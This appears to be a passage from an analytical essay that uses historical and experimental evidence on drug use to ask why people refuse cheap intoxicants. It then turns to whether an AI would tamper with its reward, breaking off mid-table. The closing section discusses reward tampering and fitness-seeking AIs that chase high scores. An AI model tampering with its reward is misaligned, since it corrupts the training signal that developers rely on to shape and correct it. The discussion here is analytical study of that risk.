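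People can answer some hypothetical questions about drugs accurately. In the 2014 account of the heroin study, the amounts of heroin that users chose in the laboratory closely matched what they had bought in real life, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. For marijuana and beer, which were not their main drugs, the correlation was only about 0.4. If regular drug users find it hard to say how much beer they would buy, someone who has never used heroin has even less experience to draw on, and would also have to guess what their friends would think of heroin after years of legal sales.

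Price studies are limited in a different way, because they detect only the people whose decisions change. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Carla each expect a reward of 10 from heroin and refuse it because its downsides total 12. Suppose money accounts for 1 unit of Ana's total, 3 of Ben's and 1 of Carla's. If heroin became free, Ben's total would fall to 9 and he would start taking it, which shows that price matters to some people. Ana's and Carla's totals would fall only to 11, so they would still refuse. Ana cares only about reward and would take heroin if it also became safe and legal, whereas Carla would refuse even then. A price study would record both as people who don't use heroin at any price.

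## What happened when whole populations got cheap, strong intoxicants?

When a strong drug becomes cheap and easy to get, many more people take it. About a third of American soldiers in Vietnam tried heroin, compared with about 2% of Americans in SAMHSA's 2024 survey. But in most such episodes, most people did not become addicted. Cigarettes came closest to being an exception, since about two thirds of British men smoked them in the late 1940s.

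These episodes involved much bigger changes in price and supply than economists usually study, but the evidence is worse. Few governments counted users, and cheap drugs often arrived with war, poverty or political collapse, which might have driven people to drugs anyway.

### Heroin in Vietnam

By 1970, American soldiers in Vietnam could buy heroin from roadside sellers and from people who worked on their bases. It was more than 90% pure, and a day's supply cost a few dollars. It was strong enough to smoke in an ordinary cigarette, so most users did not need to inject it.

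In 1971 the US government began testing soldiers' urine before they flew home from Vietnam, and it kept those who failed until the drug had left their bodies. It also asked Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, to find out what happened to users afterwards. Robins and her colleagues took a sample of Army enlisted men who had left Vietnam in September 1971 and added more men who had failed the test. About a year later, they interviewed about 900 of these men and collected urine samples to check their answers.

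*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (2017) reports that 34% of soldiers used heroin in Vietnam and 20% had symptoms of dependence. During their first year at home, 10% tried heroin but only 1% became addicted again. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* gives the last figure as 5% because it counts only the soldiers who had been addicted in Vietnam. Of every 100 soldiers, 20 had been addicted there and one became addicted again at home.

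The team interviewed many of the men again two years later. *Vietnam Veterans Three Years After Vietnam* (Robins, Helzer and colleagues, 1998; first published in 1977) tested several common beliefs about heroin. The men's experience did not fit the beliefs that addiction is more or less permanent without long treatment and that former addicts must abstain completely. About half of those who had been addicted in Vietnam used heroin or a similar drug again at home, but only about 12% became addicted again at any time in the three years, and few had received much treatment.

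These are the best numbers from any of the episodes, because the researchers drew their sample from a whole population and found nearly everyone they looked for. But they cover only young enlisted men who left in a single month, and the criteria for dependence were looser than modern ones.

The study also suggests that cheap, pure heroin is more addictive in practice than the heroin sold on American streets. Of the soldiers who used it, 59% had symptoms of dependence, compared with about a quarter to a third of heroin users in household surveys. This is surprising because so many ordinary young men tried heroin in Vietnam, while the few who try it at home may be unusually vulnerable. Either price and purity matter a great deal, or life in a war zone made the soldiers vulnerable too.

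### Why both readings claim the soldiers

The soldiers behaved as we would expect if drug use depends on price and risk. Many took heroin when it was cheap, pure and smokable, and most gave it up when it became expensive, heavily diluted and likely to get them arrested.

Supporters of the values reading can point to the two thirds of soldiers who never tried heroin, although it was easy to buy. They can also argue that the others stopped because they had returned to families, jobs and plans that heroin would have threatened. Filter's *Vietnam Vets Proved That Addiction Is a Product of Life Circumstances* takes a similar view and rejects a lack of supply as the explanation, because 85% of the soldiers said that opioids were readily available at home. But a heroin habit at home cost many times what it had cost in Vietnam, and American street heroin was so weak at the time that most users injected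 it.

Others cite the study as evidence that addiction is partly voluntary. The Bet On It blog post *What the Infamous Heroin Study Said* describes years of rumours that the soldiers had proved even heroin addiction to be a choice. If they did choose to stop, that alone would not show why, since someone who cares only about their own pleasure can also give up a drug when it becomes too expensive.

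A change of surroundings may also have helped. If cues trigger drug use, as Bernheim and Rangel argue, a man who had smoked heroin only in a barracks near Saigon left most of his cues behind when he flew home. He might have stopped wanting heroin without weighing its drawbacks or his family's needs.

Going home changed the drug's price and purity, the legal risk, the men's company and their prospects all at once, so we cannot tell which change mattered most. The urine test is a little more informative, because the men took it before leaving Vietnam. About one in ten failed, although one in five had been dependent. The test cannot have missed all the other dependent men, so many must have stopped for at least a few days to go home on time. This shows that they could respond to a strong incentive, but not whether they wanted to go home for their own comfort or for other reasons, such as seeing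 their children.

Counting addicts can't settle the matter either, because the Vietnam figures don't match the conditions of the earlier thought experiment, in which ten people received a drug without choosing it. The costs reading predicted that 60% of them would become addicted, and the values reading predicted 10%. In Vietnam, 59% of heroin users became dependent, which is close to the costs reading's prediction, but those men had chosen to try the drug. The figure for all soldiers was 20%, which is closer to the values reading's prediction, but most soldiers never took a dose.

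The 2017 review warns that people often retell the study selectively to support their own policies and theories. It lists price, availability, how users took the drug, access to other drugs, social norms, education and life circumstances as possible influences, and the study could not separate their effects.

### Opium in China

Opium became much cheaper in China during the nineteenth century. Windle (2013), in *Harms Caused by China's 1906-17 Opium Suppression Intervention*, explains that the British government in India expanded production in 1833 and lifted a cap on exports, which lowered the price. After a war with Britain and France, China legalised imports, and its own farmers began growing so many poppies that by 1905 they produced eight times as much opium as China imported. Opium had been a luxury for the political and economic elite, but as the price fell, people at every level of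 society took it up (Paulès, 2017, *Living on Borrowed Time*).

Estimates of how many people smoked opium vary widely. Windle cites two to three million users in the 1830s and 10% of the population in 1890, with local estimates ranging from 5% to 80%. Official Chinese accounts from 1906 suggest that 30–40% of people had smoked opium at some time. The United Nations drugs agency (UNODC, 2009) quotes official statistics from the same year that put opium use at almost a quarter of men and addiction at about 5% of the whole population.

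In *Opium Smoking in Late Imperial China* (1995), the historian Richard Newman disputed the idea that China was a nation of addicts. He assumed that about 40% of the population were children too young to smoke, so an overall addiction rate of 5% would mean about 8% of adults were addicted. He thought addiction needed less explanation than the fact that, with opium so cheap, "so many people smoked lightly or not at all".

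Some contemporary observers support him. Dikötter (2003), in *Patient Zero*, quotes a Shanghai doctor who thought that nearly all adult men had smoked a pipe at a wedding or festival, but that habitual smokers were very rare. Regular smokers often levelled off at seven to fifteen pipes a day. When the price soared in Canton in the late 1930s, most regular smokers there halved their consumption. There were exceptions, such as a young man in Soochow who smoked well over 200 grams a day, employed two servants to keep his pipes filled, and soon died.

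People on both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Missionaries who described skeletal addicts wanted governments to ban opium, while *Rewriting history* (2008), which defends Newman's view, comes from the Transnational Institute, a group that campaigns against harsh drug laws. Dikötter goes too far in claiming there is no medical evidence that opium harms users' health beyond mild constipation, since opioids can cause dependence and fatal overdoses. The Transnational Institute has a stronger case when it questions the statistics. China's official estimate of opium production in 1906 was over 35,000 tonnes, more than twice another estimate for 1904.

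Even if most smokers were moderate, they were using a much weaker drug than heroin. Dikötter reports that the opium smoked in China contained on average 3 or 4% morphine, and that 80–90% of the active ingredient was lost in the smoke, so a gram of opium would have delivered only about 5 milligrams of morphine. Many people also took opium as a medicine. In Taiwan, then under Japanese rule, 93% of opium smokers had first used it medicinally, according to a Japanese report quoted by the Transnational Institute.

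The Chinese government suppressed opium by force. In 1906 it announced a gradual ban, and by 1911 production had fallen by 89%. Windle describes officials destroying crops, confiscating land, and torturing or executing farmers. In 1917 British and Chinese inspectors declared the country free of opium production, but the state was already breaking up, and warlords revived the trade to pay for their armies. The Communists suppressed it again after 1949. Because the government attacked both supply and demand, we can't tell from its success whether smokers would have given up opium for other things.

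### Gin in London

London's gin craze began after Parliament restricted imports of French brandy and, in 1690, ended the London distillers' monopoly, so that almost anyone could make and sell spirits. England taxed about 2.5 million gallons of spirits in 1720 and about 8 million in 1743, which was more than a gallon for every person in the country. Londoners probably drank far more than the national average.

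Nobody counted the drinkers, so we don't know how many Londoners were addicted. The harm from gin is also hard to measure. Burials in London far outnumbered baptisms in the 1740s, but disease and bad harvests killed many people too, and burials had exceeded baptisms before gin became popular.

Parliament's first serious attempt to stop the gin craze failed. In 1736 it imposed a tax of 20 shillings a gallon and an annual licence fee of £50, equal to about £9,000 today. Sellers ignored the law, and in 1743 Parliament replaced it with lower taxes and fees that they were more willing to pay. It tightened the rules again in 1751, and by 1757 stricter licensing and expensive grain had ended the craze.

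The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 1825, when Parliament cut the duty on spirits by nearly 40% and consumption rose sharply. This supports the costs reading, since Londoners had evidently kept their taste for cheap gin after the earlier fall in drinking.

### Vodka in Russia

In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against alcohol, closing shops and distilleries and raising prices. *Alcohol and Early Death in Russia* (Treisman, 2008) cites estimates that the average Russian drank 14.2 litres of pure alcohol in 1984 and 10.6 in 1987. Life expectancy rose for both men and women, and one researcher estimated that the campaign saved 1.22 million lives. But the government lost tax revenue, people made their own alcohol, and the campaign soon faded.

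Russia freed most prices in January 1992, but politicians kept vodka cheap to please voters. Treisman (2010) calculates in *Death and prices* that vodka's real price fell by 77% between December 1990 and December 1994. Over the same period, the vodka an average monthly income could buy rose from about 10 litres to more than 46. Alcohol consumption climbed back to 14.6 litres of pure alcohol per person, and deaths from alcohol poisoning rose from 10.8 to 37.8 per 100,000 people.

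Total deaths rose as well. *Autopsy on an Empire* (Brainerd and Cutler, 2005) reports that male life expectancy fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994. The death rate among men aged 35 to 44 rose by 74%, while infant mortality fell. Alcohol is a likely explanation, because working-age men were the heaviest drinkers. In Moscow, more people died of heart disease, accidents and violence at weekends, when binge drinking was most common.

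Demographers trust the death figures more than the drinking figures, which have to include guesses about home-made vodka. In a survey in the Siberian city of Novosibirsk, just over half of men drank at least 80 grams of pure alcohol (about a quarter of a litre of vodka) in one sitting at least once a month. In the United States, 24% of men drank more than 60 grams that often. Drinking this much once a month can be fatal, but it does not mean that someone is addicted.

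The death rate fell after 1994, rose again to a peak in 2003, and then declined. An Inter Press Service article reports that Russians drank less than half as much vodka in 2015 as in the early 1990s, having switched partly to beer and wine.

### From OxyContin to fentanyl

In 1996 the American company Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a pill containing a large dose of the opioid oxycodone, and persuaded many doctors that patients rarely became addicted to it. The pill released the drug slowly, but users discovered they could crush it and take the whole dose at once. Other companies sold similar pills, which also contributed to the crisis that followed.

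In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that turned into a gummy paste when crushed. This was an unusually clear test of what happens when one source of reward suddenly becomes harder to use. Evans, Lieber and Power found that the change did not reduce combined deaths from heroin and other opioids, because a heroin death replaced each death it prevented. Deaths involving heroin rose from 3,036 in 2010 to 12,989 in 2015, according to The Outline's *More people are dying of heroin overdoses*. Some of that rise came from dealers adding fentanyl to heroin, which made each dose more dangerous.

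Many users therefore seem to have switched to a drug with a worse reputation and a greater risk of prison. But they were already taking opioids, so we can learn little from their choices about why other people never start.

Fentanyl then replaced much of the heroin supply. In 2022 about 108,000 Americans died of drug overdoses, and roughly three quarters of those deaths involved opioids. The total fell by about a quarter in 2024 but remained far higher than in the 1990s. In the government's 2022 household survey, which misses many of the heaviest users, about 3% of people aged 12 and over had misused opioids in the past year and about 2% had an opioid use disorder.

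### The cigarette

Cigarettes became cheap in the 1880s, when factories began rolling them by machine. The average American adult smoked 54 cigarettes in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, about 12 a day. In Britain, 65% of men and 41% of women smoked cigarettes in 1948. Sales records and large surveys make these figures fairly reliable, although smokers tend to understate how much they smoke.

Tobacco has killed more people than any other drug described here. Smoking kills about half of smokers who never quit, and the World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century.

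Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General warned the public in 1964. Governments later raised taxes, restricted advertising and banned smoking in many public places, and smoking gradually became less socially acceptable. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to about 11% in the early 2020s. Because cigarettes remained legal, people gave them up far more slowly than Chinese farmers gave up growing poppies.

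### Cheap supply or despair?

Hardship could explain why people turned to gin in London's slums, vodka in a collapsing economy or heroin in a war. That explanation would not by itself favour either reading, because both predict that people with little to lose are easier to tempt.

Russia offers the best chance to separate the effects of despair from those of supply, because surveys there recorded people's mood as well as their drinking. Treisman found that death rates fell in the years when Russians reported the most despair and rose when they felt better. In the early 1990s, more optimistic and better-paid Russians were more likely to drink to excess. We would expect this if people drank more because they could afford more vodka.

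Brainerd and Cutler give more weight to despair. They concluded that alcohol and stress about the future were the two most important causes of the rise in deaths, though much of the rise remained unexplained. Between 1989 and 1994, male death rates generally rose most in the formerly communist countries whose economies shrank most. But this link almost disappeared over the following six years, and Poland and the Czech Republic had severe economic shocks with hardly any increase in deaths.

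Treisman found that the average Russian's monthly income bought more than four times as much vodka in 1994 as in 1990. This contradicts the objection in the Inter Press Service article that Russians' real incomes fell even more sharply than the price of vodka. The objection may still hold for the poorest Russians, whose incomes fell furthest.

Drinking fell by a quarter in three years during Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, which is hard to explain by mood alone because people's lives did not improve comparably. Cigarettes spread through rich and poor countries, in good times and bad. Cheap supply therefore looks like the more consistent cause of large rises in use, while hardship may help determine which users come to serious harm.

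Yet cheap supply does not affect everyone equally. In Dagestan, a mostly Muslim region of Russia where custom discourages drinking, the death rate fell slightly between 1990 and 2005, from 6.2 to 5.9 per 1,000 people, while the national rate rose from 11.2 to 16.1. Across Russia, death rates tended to rise less in regions with more Muslims. Religious belief may have kept people from drinking, as the values reading suggests, but so may fear of their neighbours' disapproval.

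### How many people became heavy users?

The table compares the episodes at or near their peaks. "Heavy use" means something different in almost every row, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Episode | Share who used | Share who used heavily | Quality of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gin, London, 1740s | Unknown | Unknown | Poor |
| Opium, China, 1906 | Almost a quarter of men | About 5% of the population addicted | Poor |
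| Cigarettes, Britain, 1948 | 65% of men, 41% of women | Perhaps a quarter of adults dependent | Good for use, rough for dependence |
| Heroin, US soldiers in Vietnam, 1971 | 34% | 20% with symptoms of dependence | Good |
| Vodka, Russia, mid-1990s | Most adults | Just over half of men in one city binged monthly | Fair |
| Opioids, United States, 2022 | About 3% misused them | About 2% with a disorder | Fair, probably too low |

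The estimate for cigarettes assumes that half of regular smokers were dependent, as in the American survey of weekly nicotine users. If the true share was nearer 80%, about half of British men were dependent on cigarettes.

Where we have figures for addiction, only a minority of people became addicted, even when the drug was cheap and strong. This counts against the idea that almost anyone will become addicted if the drug is cheap enough. But the rises were large, and the values reading predicts only a small rise when prices fall and values stay the same. Its supporters can reply that values changed too. Soldiers in Vietnam, for example, were far from the people and plans that might have kept them off heroin.

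That reply does not work for cigarettes, because most smokers lived with their families and went to work as usual. The obvious alternative is that smoking did not seem to threaten anything they cared about. Until the 1950s, a cigarette seemed about as dangerous as a cup of coffee, and the values reading is consistent with people accepting pleasures they think are harmless.

After 1964, however, smokers had good reason to think cigarettes might kill them and leave their children without a parent, but a quarter of American adults still smoked in 1990. Many had become dependent as teenagers, before the warnings, and most smokers say they want to quit, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But young people who had grown up with health warnings on every packet also kept starting, and in 1997 more than a third of American high-school students had smoked in the past month.

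Smoking is also hard to explain if people refuse drugs to protect their future rewards, since a patient reward-seeker would hardly risk ten years of life for such a mild pleasure. Both this explanation and the one based on values assume that people look ahead, and teenage smokers often expect to quit long before the damage is done. No single cigarette seems to put a family or a career at risk, whereas most people see heroin as a threat from the first dose. If people refuse heroin because of their values, those values may do little to protect them from a drug that harms them slowly.

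## What do people choose when the usual costs are removed?

Nobody has offered a large group of ordinary people a free, safe and unlimited supply of pleasure. But doctors in several countries give pure heroin to people who are already dependent on it, and most of these patients keep taking it for years without needing ever larger doses. When researchers ask people about imaginary sources of perfect pleasure, most say they would turn down a machine that replaced their lives with pleasant illusions, but about half say they would take a pill that made them feel wonderful and left them in touch with the world.

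### Pure heroin from a clinic

Switzerland introduced heroin-assisted treatment in 1994. Patients must be adults who have been dependent on opioids for at least two years, have tried treatment at least twice without success, and have suffered physical, mental or social harm. They usually take the heroin at a clinic under supervision. The treatment removes the need to pay a dealer, the uncertainty about what the drug contains and the risk of arrest. Patients still face tolerance and withdrawal, and must also give up time to attend. *Patients’ satisfaction with heroin-assisted treatment* reports that in Norway, where clinics opened in 2022, patients may spend up to two hours there every day.

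Perneger, Mino and Giner (2000), in *Patterns of opiate use in a heroin maintenance programme*, examined the daily records of 37 patients in Geneva, who injected an average of 466 milligrams of heroin a day. Many also took methadone, a slower-acting opioid that patients swallow. The combined daily dose rose by 30 milligrams a month for the first three months, then fell by 12 milligrams a month. At those rates, a patient would return to the starting dose seven or eight months after the peak. If people always wanted more of any reward they could easily get, doses should have kept rising.

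However, 16 of the 20 Swiss centres that replied to a survey by Meyer and Quinto (2025) capped the amount a patient could inject in a day, nearly always at 400 to 800 milligrams. If the Geneva clinic also had a cap, that could explain why doses stopped rising. It would not explain why they fell, but doctors may have encouraged patients to cut down. Because of tolerance, even someone who cared only about reward might see little point in raising the dose further.

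The Swiss centres estimated that about a third of their patients took heroin only as tablets, which act more slowly than an injection. This suggests that many patients could do without the rush, but some had to take tablets because years of injecting had ruined their veins.

### Who stays, who leaves and what changes

Most patients who could keep their heroin did so. In a German trial, 344 of the 346 people who completed a year on heroin chose to continue, as Smart reports in *Evidence on the Effectiveness of Heroin-Assisted Treatment* (2018). A Spanish trial gave people who had spent nine months on methadone the option of switching to heroin. Thirteen of the 21 accepted. The other eight declined, even though all eight had injected heroin for years and the heroin on offer was pure, legal and free. The group is tiny, and the eight may have declined because methadone was already relieving their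 withdrawal.

Patients also leave over time. *Evaluating long-term effects of heroin-assisted treatment* (2003) found that 46% of the surviving members of an early Swiss group were on prescribed heroin six years after starting. According to Smart, about 31% of people who left reported trouble following the programme's rules, 24% reported moving to treatment aimed at abstinence and 22% reported moving to methadone.

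People seem to think about heroin less when they get it for free. In a small Dutch study, patients given heroin reported a sharp drop in craving within two months, and they craved it less than patients on methadone for the rest of the study. The methadone doses were rather low, which may have exaggerated the difference. People can evidently be preoccupied with a drug partly because it is hard to get.

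Crime also fell, according to police records on 426 Swiss patients who stayed in the programme for four years. In the year before treatment, 54% committed a recorded offence other than using or possessing heroin, compared with 31.5% in the first year of treatment. Crime fell by a similar amount among people who left the programme, perhaps because many went into other treatment.

Few patients, however, found jobs once a clinic supplied their heroin. Many should have if they had been unemployed only because they spent their days finding heroin and the money to pay for it. In the Swiss six-year follow-up, unemployment and reliance on benefits increased. In the German trial, employment rose from 4.4% to 10.6%, according to *New Approaches in Drug Dependence*, which still left about nine in ten patients without a job. Many patients were ill, had been out of work for years, and had to visit a clinic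 several times a day, so these results don't establish that heroin had destroyed their interest in working.

The results fit fairly well with the idea that people refuse drugs because of the costs, since most people who already enjoyed or needed heroin kept taking it when it became cheap and legal. But the patients were far from a random sample, because they had failed to stop by other means. We can learn about the decision to continue from their choices, but almost nothing about why other people never start.

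### Cocaine or five dollars

Researchers can also find out how much users want a drug by offering them an alternative. Carl Hart, an American neuroscientist, became known for experiments in which cocaine users chose between the drug and money or vouchers. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation of Medial Prefrontal and Cingulate Cortices Reduces Cocaine Self-Administration* describes a session of this kind. A volunteer first smokes a free 12-milligram dose to learn what the drug on offer is like. The volunteer then chooses nine times between another dose and $5, and must press a key to earn whichever they pick.

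Addicted users do not always choose cocaine over money. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* reports that they are less willing to give up money for a small dose than for a large one. But someone who takes the money has not necessarily given up cocaine, because they can buy some after the session. Vouchers for goods are a better test, though people can sell the goods.

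Contingency management avoids this problem by paying people only if they stay off the drug, which staff usually check with urine tests. Smart describes a Dutch trial in which 214 patients on prescribed heroin were also using cocaine. Researchers randomly chose half to receive rewards for abstaining from cocaine, and those patients went significantly longer without it. A modest incentive changed the behavior of people who had severe addictions and a free supply of heroin.

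Neither kind of experiment shows what users care about, since a pure reward-seeker and a devoted parent could both prefer the payment to the cocaine. *What does a dollar mean to you?* proposes combining payments with rewards that matter personally to the patient, such as time with other people. The proposal is untested, but an experiment could compare a $20 outing with a daughter to $20 in cash. If the outing kept people off cocaine longer, that would be some evidence that they were not simply comparing amounts of money. It wouldn't show whether they wanted their daughter's happiness or their own enjoyment of the day.

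### Rat Park

The best-known animal experiment about alternatives to drugs is Rat Park, which Bruce Alexander and his colleagues ran in Canada in the late 1970s. They kept some rats alone in small cages and others together in an enclosure of nearly nine square metres, with boxes, tubes and a climbing pole. At times, all the rats could choose between drinking water and a morphine solution. People often simplify the result, saying that only the lonely rats took morphine.

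Gage and Sumnall's *Rat Park* shows that the original results were much messier. The first study began with 32 rats, but four died, leaving only two in the group that drank the most morphine, the isolated females. On most days when the rats had a choice, those in the enclosure drank less morphine than the isolated rats, but they did drink some. When morphine was the only liquid available, they drank more than the isolated rats. The researchers also weighed bottles in the cages but counted drops in the enclosure, so a leaking bottle could have created a false difference.

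Attempts to repeat the work had mixed results. In a 1996 study that used the same method for both groups, the isolated rats drank much less morphine than Alexander's had, perhaps because breeders had changed the strain. An earlier study found that rats from the richer environment drank more cocaine. Khoo (2020), in *Have we reproduced Rat Park?*, concludes that no direct replication of the original experiments has succeeded, but that better housing and company reliably reduce how much opioid rats take. The popular conclusion is therefore partly right, though Rat Park is weak evidence for it.

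### Sweet water and other rats

Later experiments gave rats a more direct choice. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats press one lever for an injection of cocaine or another for 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with calorie-free saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices. About 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water.

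The researchers tried to reverse the preference, with little success:

| Change | What the rats did |
|---|---|
| Plain water in place of sweet water | Preferred cocaine |
| Sugar in place of saccharin | Preferred the sugar |
| Up to six times as much cocaine | Still preferred saccharin |
| Saccharin delayed by up to 18 seconds | Chose saccharin slightly less often, but still preferred it |
| Eight presses for either reward instead of two | Preferred saccharin even more strongly |
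| Three weeks of long daily access to cocaine beforehand | Still preferred saccharin |

Those 11 rats had more than tripled their daily cocaine intake, from about 7 to 26 milligrams. Researchers usually treat such an increase as a sign of addiction, yet none of the rats preferred cocaine once sweet water was available.

*Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes a very different result in rhesus monkeys that could get food only by giving up a chance of cocaine. They chose cocaine almost every time for eight days and lost 6 to 10% of their body weight. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* reports that even rats can shift towards cocaine when the sweet option takes more work, the drug dose is bigger or the wait is longer. The safest conclusion is that animals do not always choose cocaine over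 other rewards, and that their choice depends heavily on the conditions.

Rats can also prefer company to cocaine. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes experiments that Marco Venniro and his colleagues published in 2021, in which rats could press a lever to spend time with another rat. Every rat chose company every time, unless the experimenters imposed a long delay or a punishment. But social stress and peer pressure increase drug use and relapse, as El Rawas and Venniro (2022) note in *The Double Facets of Social Behavior in Drug Addiction*.

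### Refusing a drug without values

These experiments are a problem for the values reading. A rat that picks sweet water over cocaine has tried both levers, estimated what each is worth, and chosen the better one. It does this without considering how cocaine might change it, which is the kind of foresight that makes Turner's robot leave its reward button alone. If a rat can decline cocaine without that foresight, a person who declines it may not be using foresight either.

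Suppose someone values a dose of cocaine at 8 and an evening with friends at 10. They will choose the friends, and an observer might say they refused the drug out of loyalty, but they would take it if the friends cancelled. A second person, who wants to go on caring about their friends, would refuse the drug even on an empty evening because it could make them care less in the future. A full and pleasant life should lead both people to refuse most of the time, so the fact that contented people rarely take drugs does not favour the values reading.

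The rats' choices don't show that they care about each other rather than about reward. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* found that rats would work to switch on the neurons that meeting a young rat had activated. Company therefore seems to be rewarding in much the same way as direct brain stimulation. A harder test would let the rat choose between the other rat and artificial activation of those neurons.

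The experiments don't fit a simple version of the costs reading either. The cocaine was pure and freely available, and many rats declined it even though they weren't punished for taking it. Taking it only meant missing the sweet water. Under the definitions used so far, that counts as a cost because the rat loses some of its own reward, but it is a very ordinary one that would remain even if the drug were safe. People might turn down even a perfect drug on most days because they would rather do something else.

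No such explanation works if the artificial reward is better than anything else available. People, unlike rats, can consider an offer of such a reward in advance.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine a machine that could make them feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe the experience was real. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after other people. If pleasure is all that matters to us, we should plug in.

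Most people say they would refuse, but the share depends heavily on how researchers ask. The table shows results reviewed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

| Choice | Share who turned down the pleasure | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine (Nozick's 1974 version) | 84% | Weijers |
| Enter the machine (a shorter version) | 71% | Hindriks and Douven |
| Take a pill that gives only pleasant experiences | 47% | Hindriks and Douven |
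| Choose for a stranger who has already spent half their life in the machine | 45% | Weijers |
| Leave a machine you have been in all along | 13% | De Brigard |

The last figure comes from an experiment by the philosopher Felipe De Brigard, who told students that their lives so far had been an illusion and asked whether they wanted to leave the machine. Only 13% did, but he had also told this group that their real life was in a maximum-security prison. When he said nothing about their real life, the students split roughly evenly. Writers often cite the 13% as proof of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. An even split is still far from 84%, so the starting point clearly matters, but less than the 13% suggests.

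Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. But preferring the life you already have isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who has just learned that they live in a machine may want to stay because everyone they love seems to be there. We would expect this on the values reading, since people judge a change by the attachments they already have.

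Choosing for a stranger removes most of those attachments. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to minimize bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half their time in the machine and had most of their best experiences there. Just over half of participants (55%) thought the stranger should choose the machine. So when people set their own lives aside, they no longer strongly preferred reality. Their usual preference for it could come from attachment to their own family and plans or from a simple dislike of change.

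### Are people's reasons mistakes?

Many people who refuse the experience machine do not accept the conditions of the thought experiment. Weijers found that 34% of them ignored some part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Guido Löhr tested philosophers and other people, and found that the philosophers were no better at accepting the conditions. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others rejected part of the story or added something to it.

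Some people refuse the machine because they worry it will break down, which supports the view that people refuse because of the costs. They are refusing a risky machine, just as they might refuse a risky drug, and we don't know what they would do with a reliable one.

Other answers point the other way. One of Weijers's participants said, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in Löhr's study mentioned a husband and son. Researchers classify these answers as errors, because Nozick had told people not to worry about anyone else, and because his question was about what makes a life good for the person living it. But anyone who wants to know why people refuse artificial reward should be very interested in them. People who keep thinking about their families after a philosopher has told them not to are behaving as the values reading predicts. (They might also be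 giving the answer that sounds most respectable.)

The pill is the offer closest to a perfect drug. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would enter the machine but 53% would take the pill. A pill is more familiar than a tank full of electrodes, which may account for part of the difference. It also changes how people feel without replacing the world, so someone who took it could still go home to their family.

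The values reading predicts that people will accept a pleasure that does not make them neglect their family, so it can explain that increase better than it can explain a flat refusal of all artificial pleasure. The costs reading can explain the increase only if people thought the machine was more dangerous or less pleasurable than the pill. It is worse at explaining why 47% refused the pill, unless they suspected a hidden drawback. Some may have wanted their feelings to match what was happening to them, and disliked the thought of feeling delighted at a funeral.

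### How far can we trust imagined choices?

Small changes in wording have large effects. In a YouGov poll, 21% of Americans said they would take risk-free recreational drugs, less than half the share who would take Hindriks and Douven's pill. The word "drugs" may have reminded people of addicts and dealers even after the pollsters removed the risks. The samples also differed, and Weijers and De Brigard mostly questioned students.

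Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives, one real and one in a machine. More than 90% thought that a stranger should choose the real one. This doesn't show how strong their preference was, because they could not answer that the two lives were equally good, and even someone who cared very little about reality would then pick the real one. To measure how much people care, researchers would have to make the real life steadily less pleasant and see when people switched to the machine.

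Experience also matters. Even regular heroin users were poor at predicting their purchases of other drugs, and nobody has used an experience machine. People's answers about the machine might be a fair guide to whether they would start using it but a very poor guide to whether they would stop, because they are answering before they have tried it.

Taken at face value, the surveys suggest that between half and four fifths of people would turn down artificial pleasure for themselves even without its usual drawbacks, and that the share would be closer to half if it didn't affect their relationships. The exact shares are unreliable, but the difference between the machine and the pill is more informative than either figure alone because the same researchers asked about both. It suggests that many people who refuse artificial pleasure object mainly to what it would replace. Many others would refuse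 it anyway, though these studies don't show how many of them would still refuse a real pill.

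## Would tampering with its reward cost an AI what drugs cost a person?

Tampering with its reward would not harm an AI in most of the ways that drugs harm a person. The AI would have no body to damage and no drugs to buy, and it probably wouldn't go through withdrawal. If people refuse heroin for those reasons, we can learn little from their refusal about what an AI would do. But a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually has no reward to collect once its training is over. Tampering could also harm an AI in ways that drugs don't harm people, and it might still damage other things the AI cares about.

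### When a language model has a reward

After a separate program has scored a language model's attempts at a task, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the score normally goes to the training program and never to the model. It compares the process to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. (A commenter added that developers could show a model its reward, but that common methods do not.)

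A heroin user feels the drug soon after taking it. But a model in training finishes its attempt before the score is used to update it, so there may be nothing for it to enjoy afterwards. Once people are using the model, developers have usually stopped updating it based on scores, so a faked score would have no effect on it.

An AI could still want a high score, just as a person can want to be famous after death. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that it is unclear what such an AI would do if it realised that nobody was scoring it. It might act as if it could still be in training, fall back on other motives, or reconsider what it wants, with unpredictable results. Heroin users don't have this problem, because the drug works whenever they take it.

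### Which costs carry over?

The table compares heroin with tampering by an AI that is still in training or expects more training.

| Cost | Person taking heroin | AI tampering with its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm | Overdose, infection, poor health | None, but it may stop improving at its task |
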